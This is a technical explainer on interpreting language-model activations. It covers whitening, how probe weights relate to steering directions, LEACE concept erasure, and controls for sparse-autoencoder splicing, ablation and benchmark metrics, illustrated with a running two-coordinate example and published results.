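Haufe and colleagues call the decoding weights a filter, and the change that the signal produces across the channels a pattern. Here the pattern is (1, 0). A filter has to cancel noise as well as pick up the signal, so a large weight can serve either purpose. For a single readout w·x, they prove that the matching pattern is

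a = Σw / Var(w·x),

where Σ is the covariance of the data. Up to scale, each entry of a is the covariance between one channel and the readout.

In the running example Σ = diag(100, 1), so Σ(0.1, 1) = (10, 1), which is the writing direction again. This holds for any whitening matrix W, because WᵀW = Σ⁻¹ implies W⁻¹ = ΣWᵀ. Converting a probe's weights into a pattern therefore gives the same direction as expressing the probe in whitened space and mapping it back with the writing rule. Haufe and colleagues point out that filters and patterns can only be proportional if the channels are uncorrelated. That condition isn't sufficient. In the example x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, but the filter (0.1, 1) and the pattern (10, 1) are 79 degrees apart, and they would coincide if the variances were equal.

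A pattern is still only an association, so a researcher has to test whether steering with it works.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) ran such a test in language models. Let Δ be the difference between the mean activations of two classes of text, such as true and false answers. Whitening turns it into WΔ. The writing rule maps this back to Δ, a common choice of steering vector. The reading rule maps it to WᵀWΔ = Σ⁻¹Δ. If Σ is the covariance within the classes, this is the Fisher discriminant, the direction whose readout has the most variance between classes relative to the variance within them. They tried a series of directions running from a regularised version of the discriminant to Δ, in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They compared steering effects at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same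 amount.

The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. AUROC is the probability that a random example with the concept scores above a random example without it. The mean difference had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.89 when used as a probe. But for truthfulness, a direction at or near the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. Across two concepts and ten layers in each model, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were in 59 of 60 cases. Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness still steered the model, even though it was almost useless as a probe, with an AUROC of 0.60.

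The results for sentiment were less clear, because in the main experiment the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker attribute most of this to having probed and steered on different texts, and the difference between the probing and steering directions was clearer when the texts matched. The mean difference also wasn't always the best steering vector, and for sentiment an intermediate direction often did better. The conversion rules therefore ensure that a researcher tests the intervention found in whitened space, but not that this intervention is the best one.

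### Removing a direction

To remove a unit direction u in whitened space, a researcher replaces z with z − u(uᵀz). In the original coordinates this becomes

x − W⁻¹u uᵀW(x − μ),

or x − W⁻¹uuᵀWx if the mean is zero. The map measures the activation with the reading direction Wᵀu and subtracts along the writing direction W⁻¹u. Because these differ, the result is an oblique projection: activations move at a slant onto the line or plane that remains, instead of perpendicular to it.

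For u = (1, 1)/√2, the oblique projection sends the earlier displacement (20, 3) to (−5, 0.5). An orthogonal projection that removes (10, 1) in the original space sends the same displacement to about (−0.10, 0.99). Both projections send the writing direction (10, 1) to zero, but they leave different activations.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, use an oblique projection on purpose. Their method erases a concept so that no linear classifier can predict it better than a constant guess, while changing the activations as little as possible. They prove that linear classifiers fail in this way exactly when every class has the same mean activation. The smallest edit that achieves this, in mean squared distance, whitens the activations, projects orthogonally, and unwhitens the result. For two classes, the formula simplifies to

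x − Δ · (ΔᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ),

where Σ is the covariance of all the activations. LEACE thus measures the concept with a discriminant and subtracts along the mean difference.

An oblique projection can do better because erasure fixes only the direction to remove, leaving the method free to choose where the activations land. Suppose the class means in the running example differ along (10, 1). An orthogonal projection puts every activation on the line through (1, −10), where the data hardly vary, and keeps 2% of the total variance. LEACE puts them on the line through (10, −1) and keeps 50%. The mean squared change is 99.0 for the orthogonal projection and 50.5 for LEACE.

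LEACE also avoids some of the arbitrariness of whitening. Belrose and colleagues prove that the same map minimises the squared change under every inner product, so nobody has to choose how to measure lengths and angles. The choice of whitening matrix doesn't matter either, because a rotation applied after whitening cancels when the result is mapped back to the original coordinates. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) derives the same eraser with a different whitening matrix and likewise notes that it isn't generally a symmetric projection.

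The choice of projection can change a conclusion about the network. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with SAL, an earlier method that uses an orthogonal projection. Erasing random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.69. They write that they would have overestimated the effect of part of speech if they had used only SAL. SAL also omits the correction for the mean, so the difference in projection may not explain the whole gap between the two methods.

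A drawback of oblique projections is that they can lengthen activations. Removing one direction can stretch an activation by a factor of up to 1 divided by the cosine of the angle between the reading and writing directions. In the example, this limit is 1/0.198, or about 5, and the displacement (0, 1) becomes (−5, 0.5). In some models, Belrose and colleagues found that activations grew until the outputs were no longer valid numbers. They fixed this by mixing in just enough of the orthogonal projection to keep the total variance from rising.

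Making the class means equal does not remove everything a network could use. *MANCE* (2026) points out that if one class varies more than the other along some axis, a non-linear probe can still recover the concept after LEACE. The paper's method removes the two axes along which the class covariances differ most.

*MidSteer* (2026) proves that ablating a steering vector without whitening matches LEACE when the activations have mean zero and identity covariance. Raw activations seldom meet these conditions, so orthogonal ablation in the original space is generally a different experiment from orthogonal ablation in whitened space.

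### Common errors

**Steering with a reading direction.** Probes and steering vectors are both stored as lists of d numbers, so it's easy to use one as the other. But adding the same probe to the activations has different effects in different coordinates. For example, one researcher fits a probe in the original space, gets (0.1, 1), and adds it to the activations. Another fits the same probe after whitening, gets (1, 1), and adds it to the whitened activations, which moves the original activations by (10, 1).

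*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* proves that no fixed rule for turning reading directions into writing directions gives consistent answers under every invertible change of coordinates, so one must first choose an inner product. Using a probe's weights unchanged as a writing direction amounts to choosing the ordinary dot product in the coordinates where the probe was fitted.

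The same two rules apply to maps between models, and Sadeghi and Becker measured how well probes work when converted with the wrong one. Probes converted for Gemma with the reading rule, which is the correct one for probes, kept 86% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probes. With the writing rule they kept at most 17%, and one fell below chance. Probes converted for Llama and Qwen with the writing rule kept 62% to 87%, so a probe that works reasonably well may still have been converted incorrectly.

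**Forgetting the mean.** Suppose the mean μ in the running example is (50, 0). Applying the reading direction (0.1, 1) to x without subtracting μ first gives a value that is 5 too high. The ranking of activations stays the same, but a threshold set for the correct values no longer applies. In an ablation, leaving out μ subtracts an extra (25, 2.5) from every activation, which is 2.5 standard deviations in each coordinate. This shift might change the model's behaviour even if the feature is irrelevant.

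A paper that reports a cosine should name both the space and the kind of direction. The same pair of findings had a cosine of 0 after whitening, 0.980 as writing directions and −0.980 as reading directions. For two reading directions, the cosine in whitened space is the correlation between their readouts over the data. For two writing directions, that cosine equals the cosine in the original space under the Mahalanobis metric, which, as Cain explains, measures displacements relative to the spread of the data.

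### Small variances and the regularising constant

The smallest standard deviations have the largest effect on whitening and are hard to estimate. If there are fewer activations than dimensions, the estimated variance is zero in some directions, so exact whitening is impossible.

Whitening usually adds a small constant ε to the variance λ along each principal component, so it divides by √(λ + ε) instead of √λ. The resulting variance is λ/(λ + ε), which is close to 1 when λ is much larger than ε and close to λ/ε when λ is much smaller. Directions with variance much smaller than ε therefore still have a variance well below 1 after whitening, instead of being scaled up to match the rest.

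If we add a third coordinate to the example, uncorrelated with the others and with standard deviation 0.01, exact whitening multiplies it by 100. Whitening with ε = 0.01 multiplies it by only about 10, so its standard deviation becomes 0.1 instead of 1. ε barely affects the other two coordinates. The whitened vector (0, 0, 1) now maps back to a reading direction of length 10, instead of 100 under exact whitening, and to a writing direction of length 0.1, instead of 0.01. The constant thus limits how strongly a reading direction can amplify noise, but a unit push along this whitened axis now moves the activation by ten of its standard deviations, far outside what the network normally computes.

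Converting back to the original coordinates requires the inverse of the regularised matrix, which multiplies by √(λ + ε). If a researcher whitens with ε but unwhitens without it, x₃ comes back at a tenth of its original size. To test the conversion, the researcher can whiten some held-out activations, convert them back, and compare them with the originals. To check the writing rule, they can add the converted d to x and confirm that z moves by d′.

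The size of ε matters only relative to the variances. Sadeghi and Becker found an average within-class variance per dimension of about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. Adding 1 to every variance would overwhelm most of the covariance structure in Llama and hardly affect a typical direction in Gemma. They therefore set their constant as a multiple of this average, and probes worked best when it was roughly equal to the average, which is heavy regularisation. With a constant close to zero, their formula approached the part of the mean difference lying in directions where the training texts showed no variation within a class. It did not approach the Fisher discriminant because they had fewer examples than dimensions.

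LEACE's formula instead uses a pseudoinverse, which leaves out directions with zero variance rather than dividing by zero, so the eraser doesn't change them. This works well for a direction that is constant, such as the one LayerNorm removes. But someone still has to choose the cutoff below which a variance counts as zero, and a direction just above that cutoff is amplified the most.

Exact erasure also removes weak relationships as completely as strong ones. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* describes a case where the concept has as many dimensions as the activation and the matrix of covariances between them is invertible. Exact LEACE then erases the whole activation, even though some of those covariances are small. Regularised LEACE does not necessarily do so, and a paper should state which version it used. If a converted direction turns sharply when ε changes by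 a factor of ten, it depends on variances that could not be estimated reliably from the data.

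## Testing whether later layers use the finding

A direction can be converted to the original coordinates without error and still have no effect on the model's behavior. Suppose two networks have the same activations as the running example (x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, with means of zero and standard deviations of 10 and 1) but differ in the next layer. Network A computes y = x₁, and network B computes y = 0.05x₁ + 5x₂.

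PCA, whitening and SAEs use only the activations, so they give the same results for both networks, but ablation can distinguish the two. The last two rows of this table give the mean squared change in y when a coordinate is set to its mean, as a share of the variance of y.

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activation variance | 99% | 1% |
| Share of variance after whitening | 50% | 50% |
| Output variance lost by ablation, network A | 100% | 0% |
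| Output variance lost by ablation, network B | 1% | 99% |

In network B, keeping only x₁ preserves 99% of the activation variance but loses 99% of the output variance. Whitening corrects this serious mistake by ranking x₂ equally with x₁. In network A, whitening is misleading because it raises the rank of a coordinate that later layers don't use.

Four of the five checks below involve the later layers, and the fifth tests whether the method would have reported the finding anyway. They are ordered roughly by how much of a finding must be correct for it to pass.

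### Splicing in the reconstruction

The cheapest check is the splice, in which the researcher must undo the transform before putting the reconstruction back into the model. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a widely used set of SAE evaluations, report its result as "loss recovered":

(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀).

H_orig is the loss of the intact model, H* is the loss with the reconstruction spliced in, and H₀ is the loss when zeros replace the activation. Zeros usually raise the loss so much that a reconstruction can score well even if it noticeably harms the model. If the three losses are 3.0, 3.5 and 13, the score is 0.95, but the model gives the correct token about 40% less probability on (geometric) average. A paper should therefore also report the increase in loss, H* − H_orig. This increase is zero if the correct token keeps its probability while the probabilities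 of other tokens change. The KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, does detect that change.

A splice needs a control, because any error of that size might do some harm. The obvious control is to move each activation the same distance in a random direction. Gurnee tried this on GPT-2 small in early 2024 and found that SAE reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities 2 to 4.5 times as much as random errors did. Gurnee called the SAE errors pathological, and they went unexplained for some months.

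SAE errors had looked pathological largely because of the control they were compared with. A direction drawn uniformly at random ignores the shape of the data, and GPT-2 responds less to such directions than to ones along which its activations vary. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) instead used the difference between two random vectors drawn with the activations' mean and covariance. The SAE errors no longer looked pathological against this control. At layer 6, the errors and the control had nearly equal effects, though the match varied considerably between layers.

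In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) then examined the SAE errors themselves in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear map from the activation could predict about half of the error vector. The predictable and unpredictable parts each raised the loss in proportion to their size. So SAE errors raise the loss roughly as much as one would expect from their size and covariance. Since they do raise it, later layers use some of what the SAE leaves out.

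A splice's main weakness is that it scores the whole reconstruction at once. Whitening an activation and then unwhitening it, with no SAE in between, gives a perfect score, as does applying any other invertible map and then its inverse. A good score is therefore no evidence for the transform's particular axes or for any single feature.

### Training to pass the splice

SAEs can also be trained to reduce splice loss. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) did this in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* because they worried that ordinary SAEs learn more about the structure of the dataset than about the network's computation. They replaced the reconstruction error in the training loss with the KL divergence between the outputs of the spliced and original models, and kept a penalty on the size of the feature activations. In GPT-2 small, with equal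 numbers of active features, these end-to-end SAEs increased the model's loss by less than 45% of the increase caused by ordinary SAEs. An ordinary SAE that raised the loss by 0.145 needed 69 active features per token, while an end-to-end SAE needed 28 for nearly the same increase. We would expect this result if ordinary SAEs use features to represent variation like x₁ in network B.

Splicing in an end-to-end SAE changed the activations in later layers much more than splicing in an ordinary SAE did, so the model may have been computing the same output in a different way. Braun and colleagues added a penalty for these changes. The resulting SAE needed 37 active features for a loss increase of 0.125, and it changed later activations about as much as the ordinary SAE did.

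A better splice score also didn't mean that individual features had stronger effects on the output. Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations along single decoder directions and found that end-to-end features affected the output no more than ordinary ones did. Features trained on KL divergence alone had the weakest effect of the three types, though Lee and Heimersheim note that comparing them at similar sparsity may not be quite fair.

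Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, got most of the benefit with far less compute. Karvonen trained SAEs on reconstruction error as usual and added the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens, which closed 20% to 50% of the loss gap between the spliced and the intact model. Several kinds of small adapter gave similar gains, but combining them with the fine-tuning added almost nothing. Karvonen takes this to mean that ordinary SAEs share one easily corrected source of error. Scores on SAEBench's other metrics rose in some cases and fell in others, so a large improvement in splice loss does not necessarily mean the features have improved.

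*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead keeps the trained SAE fixed and fine-tunes the language model around it with a small low-rank update to the weights. This also improves splice loss, but it changes the model being explained. Suppose an SAE for network B returns x₂ at half its true size. Raising the next layer's weight on x₂ from 5 to 10 fully corrects the output, but the SAE still returns the wrong value for x₂, and the weight in the original network is still 5.

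Karvonen makes the same objection, and found that fine-tuning the SAE worked slightly better than adapting every layer of the model and much better than adapting only the layers after the SAE. If somebody plans to deploy the adapted model, its splice loss is the relevant one. Otherwise, an ablation in the original weights still has to confirm any feature found this way.

### Ablating or patching the direction

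Ablation and patching test one direction at a time, once the researcher has converted it to the original coordinates. The post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* gives the usual measure, the indirect effect:

IE = m(clean input, with a set to a_patch) − m(clean input).

Here a is the component, a_patch is its value on another input, and m is a number that measures the behaviour being studied. For subject–verb agreement, m might be the logit of "have" minus the logit of "has". If a component equals 1 on "The teacher" and 2 on "The teachers", the indirect effect is how much m rises when a researcher runs the model on "The teacher" with that component set to 2.

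The control is again a set of random directions matched for variance. In network A, a push along (10, 1) changes y by 0.995 per unit of length. Random displacements with the data's own covariance change y by the same amount, so the direction has exactly as much influence as an ordinary difference between two activations. Comparing it instead with directions at uniformly random angles, which change y by only 0.71 per unit (as a root mean square), would make the finding look 40% stronger than chance.

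For an ablation, the random directions should carry as much variance as the finding, so that each ablation alters the activations by the same amount. The ablation should also use the same kind of projection, oblique or orthogonal, for the random directions as for the finding. For a push, the control vector shouldn't contain the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim found that moving an activation towards a random target changed the output more than adding the difference between two unrelated activations, apparently because moving towards a target partly erases the original activation.

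A less obvious problem with ablating an SAE feature is that features can cancel. Suppose an SAE rebuilds the activation (20, 0) as 10 × (1, 1) plus 10 × (1, −1). Zeroing the first feature leaves (10, −10). In network B, y falls from 1 to −49.5, almost entirely because x₂ has moved from 0 to −10, a shift of ten standard deviations. Most of the drop comes from breaking the cancellation between the two features, but all of it is attributed to the first feature.

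Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found this pattern in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models. They took the 50 features that did the most damage when zeroed and split each into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it. Removing only the perpendicular part reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage, even though the reconstruction of PC1 stayed intact. Splitting a feature this way is a sensible precaution when its ablation effect is surprisingly large.

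A separate problem with patching is that it can activate pathways that stay dormant on ordinary inputs. A null result from either method applies only to the prompts and output measure tested. In network A, x₂ has no effect on y, but another part of a larger network might still use it.

### Comparing the direction with what later layers read

An ablation shows that a direction matters, but not where. To find where, one can take the dot product of the converted writing direction with the weight rows of later blocks, or with the gradient of m with respect to the activation. In network A, the gradient is (1, 0), so its dot product with x₂'s direction, (0, 1), is 0. In network B, the gradient is (0.05, 5), so the dot product is 5.

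How much a typical change in a coordinate affects the output depends on both its weight and its variance. Network B's weight on x₂ is a hundred times its weight on x₁, but a change of one standard deviation changes y by 5 for x₂ and 0.5 for x₁, a ratio of ten. Multiplying each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation gives the weights the next layer would have if its input were whitened. Whitened coordinates are therefore useful here if the researcher transforms the weights along with the activations.

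The gradient also gives a cheap estimate of the indirect effect, called attribution patching:

IE ≈ (gradient of m at a_clean) · (a_patch − a_clean).

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each component, which avoids running the model again for every one. Integrated gradients, a version that takes more compute, averages the gradient over several points between the clean and patched values. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* compares attribution patching with actual patching in Gemma-2-2B, on sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the model must choose a verb that agrees with "girls". The patched components were the parts of the residual stream that the SAEs had failed to reconstruct. The estimated and true effects were almost perfectly correlated across layers, although in places the estimate stayed flat while the true effect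 varied.

Some agreement will arise by chance. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given weight row, but its best match among 10,000 rows will have a cosine of about 0.08. A reported match should therefore be compared with the best matches of random directions among the same rows.

The gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. Heimersheim and Mendel proposed in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions* that real activations sit on plateaus, where small perturbations barely change the output. If so, a direction can have a tiny gradient but a large effect when the perturbation is large enough. The comparison can't replace an ablation, both because of this limitation and because it involves no intervention, but it can supplement one by locating the blocks that might be responsible.

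### Predicting interventions before running them

In a harder test, the researcher uses some interventions to estimate the effect of a direction, then writes down the expected effect for new prompts, strengths and combinations before running them. In the example, moving each coordinate separately changes y by 1 and 0 per unit in network A, and by 0.05 and 5 per unit in network B. A displacement of (20, 3) should therefore change y by 20 in A and by 16 in B, and both predictions are correct.

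If length in whitened space is taken as a measure of importance, the whitened analysis also predicts that moves of one standard deviation along x₁ and x₂ will have equal effects. The actual effects are 10 and 0 in network A, and 0.5 and 5 in network B. Whitening helped the researcher notice x₂ in network B, but the prediction of equal effects was wrong in both networks.

As a control, the predictions should beat those of a rule that uses only the length of each push. Such a rule may do well on small pushes, which barely change the output in any direction. In Lee and Heimersheim's GPT-2 experiments, KL divergence typically stayed flat at first and then rose fairly steadily as the push grew. Along the error directions of end-to-end SAEs, the output hardly changed up to a length of about 50 and then changed sharply. Two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. *Characterizing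 stable regions* (2024) connects this behaviour to regions of activation space where the output stays much the same. The effect of a push at one length is thus a poor guide to its effect at others, so a good set of test interventions includes some short pushes and some about as long as the distance between real activations.

If SAE features captured everything that later layers respond to, an artificial activation built from a plausible set of features should act like a real one. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tested this prediction. Artificial activations behaved more like real ones when they copied the statistics and geometry of real feature combinations than when they combined features without that structure. But they still had less pronounced plateaus, which are regions around an activation where small changes barely affect later layers.

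For a circuit, the prediction is that the circuit alone will reproduce the model's behaviour. Researchers commonly score this by replacing everything outside the circuit C with its average value and computing

F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component averaged. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* shows how an average of this ratio can mislead. One agreement circuit of about 1,000 components scored 0.833 on average. But on many prompts the full model hardly preferred either verb, so the denominator was close to zero and the ratio took extreme values. On the 16,433 prompts (of 50,538) where the model was confident, the average fell to 0.526. Even that figure described few individual prompts, because the circuit worked well on about half of them and failed almost completely on the rest. A plot of predicted against measured effects,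 prompt by prompt, would reveal both problems.

Accurate predictions are strong evidence that a direction affects the output in the way claimed. But other directions may have the same effect, as Venkatesh and Kurapath argue for steering vectors, so the predictions can't identify that direction uniquely.

### Repeating the analysis on an untrained network

The last check is to run the entire procedure, including fitting the transform, on a case where there should be nothing to find, such as an untrained network. If the result is the same, it isn't evidence of anything the model learned.

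In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to compare trained Pythia models, of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with several random versions of each. One version replaced every weight matrix with noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Another kept the trained embeddings and randomised everything else, and a third was the model before training. They also ran the trained model on fresh noise instead of token embeddings, so that no token had a consistent vector.

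For 100 features per SAE, a language model wrote a description of each feature from examples of text that activated it. The model then had to use the description to tell correctly highlighted tokens from wrongly highlighted ones. In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained one, especially among the larger models, while the version fed with noise scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also often similar for the random and trained networks.

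One possible explanation is that text is already sparse, since most words are rare, and that a random network passes this structure along. An SAE could then find an easily described feature for a particular word at any layer. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, which fits the idea that later features are more abstract, while features in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

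Heap and colleagues also cite contrary results. In earlier work, similar scores did separate trained from random one-layer transformers, and in a study of chess models, SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from the trained networks. Researchers therefore have to run the control on the specific measure and model they are using. Splice loss can't be used for this comparison because a random network predicts text very badly with or without an SAE.

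If a random network also has a feature for the word "blue", finding one in the trained network is weak evidence of learned computation. Later layers of the trained network may still use its feature, and an ablation could show that they do.

The same reasoning applies to the transform. One can replace a fitted rotation with a random one, or shuffle the scale factors that whitening assigns to the principal components. In the example, whitening gives x₁ and x₂ equal standard deviations, but swapping the factors 0.1 and 1 makes that of x₁ 100 times larger than that of x₂. This changes the ranking by variance but not the ablation results. A result that appears under any random transform of the same kind doesn't depend on the fitted one.

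A third version of the control randomises the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), baselines with random features matched trained SAEs on automatic description, probing with a few features, and causal editing.

### What SAE benchmarks measure

People who propose a transform for SAE training often support it with benchmark scores, so it matters which scores depend on the later layers. SAEBench has eight metrics:

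| Metric | How it is computed | Runs the later layers? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Splice in the reconstruction and compare the loss with that of the intact and zeroed models | Yes |
| RAVEL | Copy selected features from "Tokyo" to "Paris"; check that the model changes Paris's country but not its language | Yes |
| Unlearning | Push features typical of biology text to negative values when they activate; compare accuracy on biology and other questions | Yes |
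| Automated interpretability | A language model describes a feature, then predicts which new texts activate it | No |
| Sparse probing | Train a probe for a known concept on the k most relevant features | No |
| Feature absorption | Look for words where the feature for a first letter fails to activate and a more specific feature takes over | No |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Train a probe on data that mix two concepts, such as profession and gender; zero the features for the unwanted one and see whether the probe improves | No |
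| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Zero the features for one class; compare the damage to that class's probe with the damage to the others | No |

SCR and TPP ablate part of the SAE's reconstruction and measure the accuracy of a probe. The language model itself doesn't run, which Karvonen and colleagues count as an advantage because it saves computation. So despite using ablation, neither metric tests whether later layers use a feature, and a feature like x₂ in network A could score well on both.

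Some of these metrics may also fail to measure SAE quality. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited several of them in three ways, and SCR and TPP did worst. Chanin scored one fixed SAE five times with different random seeds. TPP with 50 ablated features averaged 0.094, but two single-run scores would have to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. With 500 ablated features, both metrics fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would mean that training makes an SAE worse if the metrics measured quality.

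Chanin also built artificial activations from 16,384 known features. With ten ablated features, a standard setting, a perfect SAE made from the true features got a lower SCR score than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. With 500, SAEs that recovered the true features better tended to have lower SCR scores (a rank correlation of −0.64). TPP with ten ablated features had almost no correlation with recovery. A version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets was the most reliable metric in the audit, although it too struggled to separate variants of the same SAE design.

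Sarawatula and Klindt report that whitening raised the TPP of SAEs trained with an L1 penalty from 0.021 to 0.098, and their SCR from 0.176 to 0.271. These are their largest gains, but they are on the two metrics that Chanin advises against using, and neither metric changed significantly for SAEs that fix the number of active features. The gain in sparse probing is more credible. Scores rose from about 0.755 to 0.81 in both types of SAE, which means that single features matched labelled concepts better after whitening. Of the five scores they report, only loss recovered is measured by running the later layers. It fell from 0.980 to 0.954 for SAEs with an L1 penalty and from 0.990 to 0.968 for the other type, so the shortfall from a perfect score more than doubled in both.

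## Judging features found after whitening

Whitening raised the probing scores of Sarawatula and Klindt's SAEs and lowered their splice scores. Interpreting these results requires knowing whether the SAEs were trained to minimise reconstruction error in the whitened or the original coordinates, because that choice changes which features training favours.

### Training an SAE on whitened activations

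Sarawatula and Klindt fit the whitening map before training and then keep it fixed. Each activation goes through four steps:

1. Whitening gives the SAE's input, z = W(x − μ).
2. The encoder turns z into sparse features f, and the decoder turns f into a reconstruction ẑ.
3. Unwhitening gives x̂ = W⁻¹ẑ + μ.
4. The loss is ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁, where ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the feature activations and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

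In the loss for their ReLU SAEs, the penalty is therefore measured in whitened units and the error in the original units. Their Top-K SAEs keep only the k largest feature activations, so they need no penalty.

One could instead compare ẑ with z during training and unwhiten only for evaluation. In the running example, x₁ has standard deviation 10 and x₂ has standard deviation 1. The table shows how much an SAE reduces its reconstruction error, and how much sparsity penalty it incurs, when it uses a single feature with a decoder column of length 1 to represent a displacement of one standard deviation along either coordinate.

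| Version | Squared error removed (x₁, x₂) | Penalty (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| No whitening | 100, 1 | 10λ, λ |
| Whitened input, error in original coordinates | 100, 1 | λ, λ |
| Whitened input, error in whitened coordinates | 1, 1 | λ, λ |

Only the last version treats the two coordinates equally. Computing the error in the original coordinates reduces the penalty for representing x₁ by a factor of ten and leaves the penalty for x₂ unchanged, so training favors the high-variance direction even more than it did without whitening.

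Whitening changes a Top-K SAE less when the error is measured in the original coordinates. Any ordinary SAE can be converted to work on whitened input by multiplying its encoder by W⁻¹ on the right and its decoder by W on the left, then adjusting the biases. The new SAE has the same features and the same error as the old one. Rescaling its decoder columns to length 1 can change which k activations are largest, and training may follow a different path, but a given reconstruction still has the same loss.

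Sarawatula and Klindt say that they compute the error in the original coordinates, but also that their method gives all directions equal importance. The second claim would be true only if they computed the error in whitened coordinates, so anyone building on their results should check which coordinates the code uses.

Their whitening map is also a rough estimate. They fitted it on 20,480 activations for Pythia-160M, which has 768 coordinates per layer, and on 32,768 for Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304. That is about 14 activations per coordinate for Gemma. Even if the activations were independent samples from a distribution without extreme values, random-matrix theory predicts that new Gemma activations would have a variance between about 0.6 and 1.9 after whitening, depending on the direction, instead of 1 in every direction. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so the true range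 is probably wider.

### The benchmark results

The theoretical case for whitening comes from a two-dimensional simulation. Sarawatula and Klindt mixed two sparse sources with a random matrix and scored about a million candidate dictionaries. The dictionaries that gave the sparsest features were also the ones that best recovered the sources after whitening, but not before. This is expected with two uncorrelated sources in two dimensions, because whitening reduces the unknown mixing matrix to a rotation. An SAE has many more features than dimensions, so no rotation can align each feature with its own axis. Sarawatula and Klindt leave the high-dimensional analysis to future work.

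For the main experiment, they trained SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens for each SAE. They used two dictionary sizes (16,384 and 65,536 features), three penalties for the ReLU SAEs, and k = 80 or 160 for the Top-K SAEs. The paper counts 40 configurations, but these settings give 20 matched pairs, or 40 trained SAEs. The averages were:

| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | Top-K | Top-K, whitened |
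|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR), 20 features | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), 20 features | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Every difference is statistically significant except those in SCR and TPP for Top-K SAEs (p = 0.23 and 0.24). The paper's headline figure, a 372% rise in TPP, is for the ReLU SAEs. An unwhitened Top-K SAE scores higher than a whitened ReLU SAE on SCR, TPP and both fidelity measures, so switching from ReLU to Top-K would give better scores on those four measures than whitening.

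The ReLU gains are unlikely to be noise. With 20 features, Chanin's repeated scores imply that two single runs must differ by about 0.06 on TPP or 0.03 on SCR for the difference to be reliable. The ReLU gains exceed both thresholds, and they are averages over 12 pairs.

It is less certain what the gains measure. In Chanin's artificial data, SCR's rank correlation with the recovery of true features was 0.65 when ten features were ablated, but −0.31 when 50 were. A setting of 20 falls between these, so SCR could be useful or misleading there.

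Another weakness of the ReLU comparison is that both SAEs in a pair use the same λ. Whitening changes the units of the feature activations, so the same λ can produce a different number of active features, and both SCR and TPP depend on how a concept is divided among features. The gains disappear with Top-K, which fixes the number of active features. Sarawatula and Klindt instead suggest that Top-K benefits less because it discards weak but informative activations. Training the ReLU SAEs to matched sparsity would help distinguish between these explanations.

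The sparse probing gain is stronger evidence because it is about equally large in both types of SAE, but sparse probing tests only the encoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder columns of a Gemma SAE, which pairs every reading direction with the wrong writing direction. Scores hardly changed for sparse probing with five features (0.858 before, 0.857 after) and for automated interpretability. The score on RAVEL, which copies features into the running model, fell from 0.697 to 0.290. So whitening seems to give SAEs better reading directions, but the sparse probing gain is no reason to steer with their decoder columns.

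Whitening plausibly improves reading directions by bringing them closer to Fisher discriminants. If an encoder row and its decoder column have the same coordinates in whitened space, the reading direction in the original space is Σ⁻¹ times the writing direction, which is the form of a Fisher discriminant. Sadeghi and Becker got their best probes from a regularised version of this discriminant. The explanation is only partial, because training can make the encoder and decoder coordinates differ.

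### Is lower fidelity the price of better features?

Sarawatula and Klindt conclude that the best trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction need not give the most interpretable features. They point to a similar pattern among Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained to reconstruct activations with nested subsets of their features. In SAEBench, these SAEs scored best on several interpretability metrics despite worse reconstruction.

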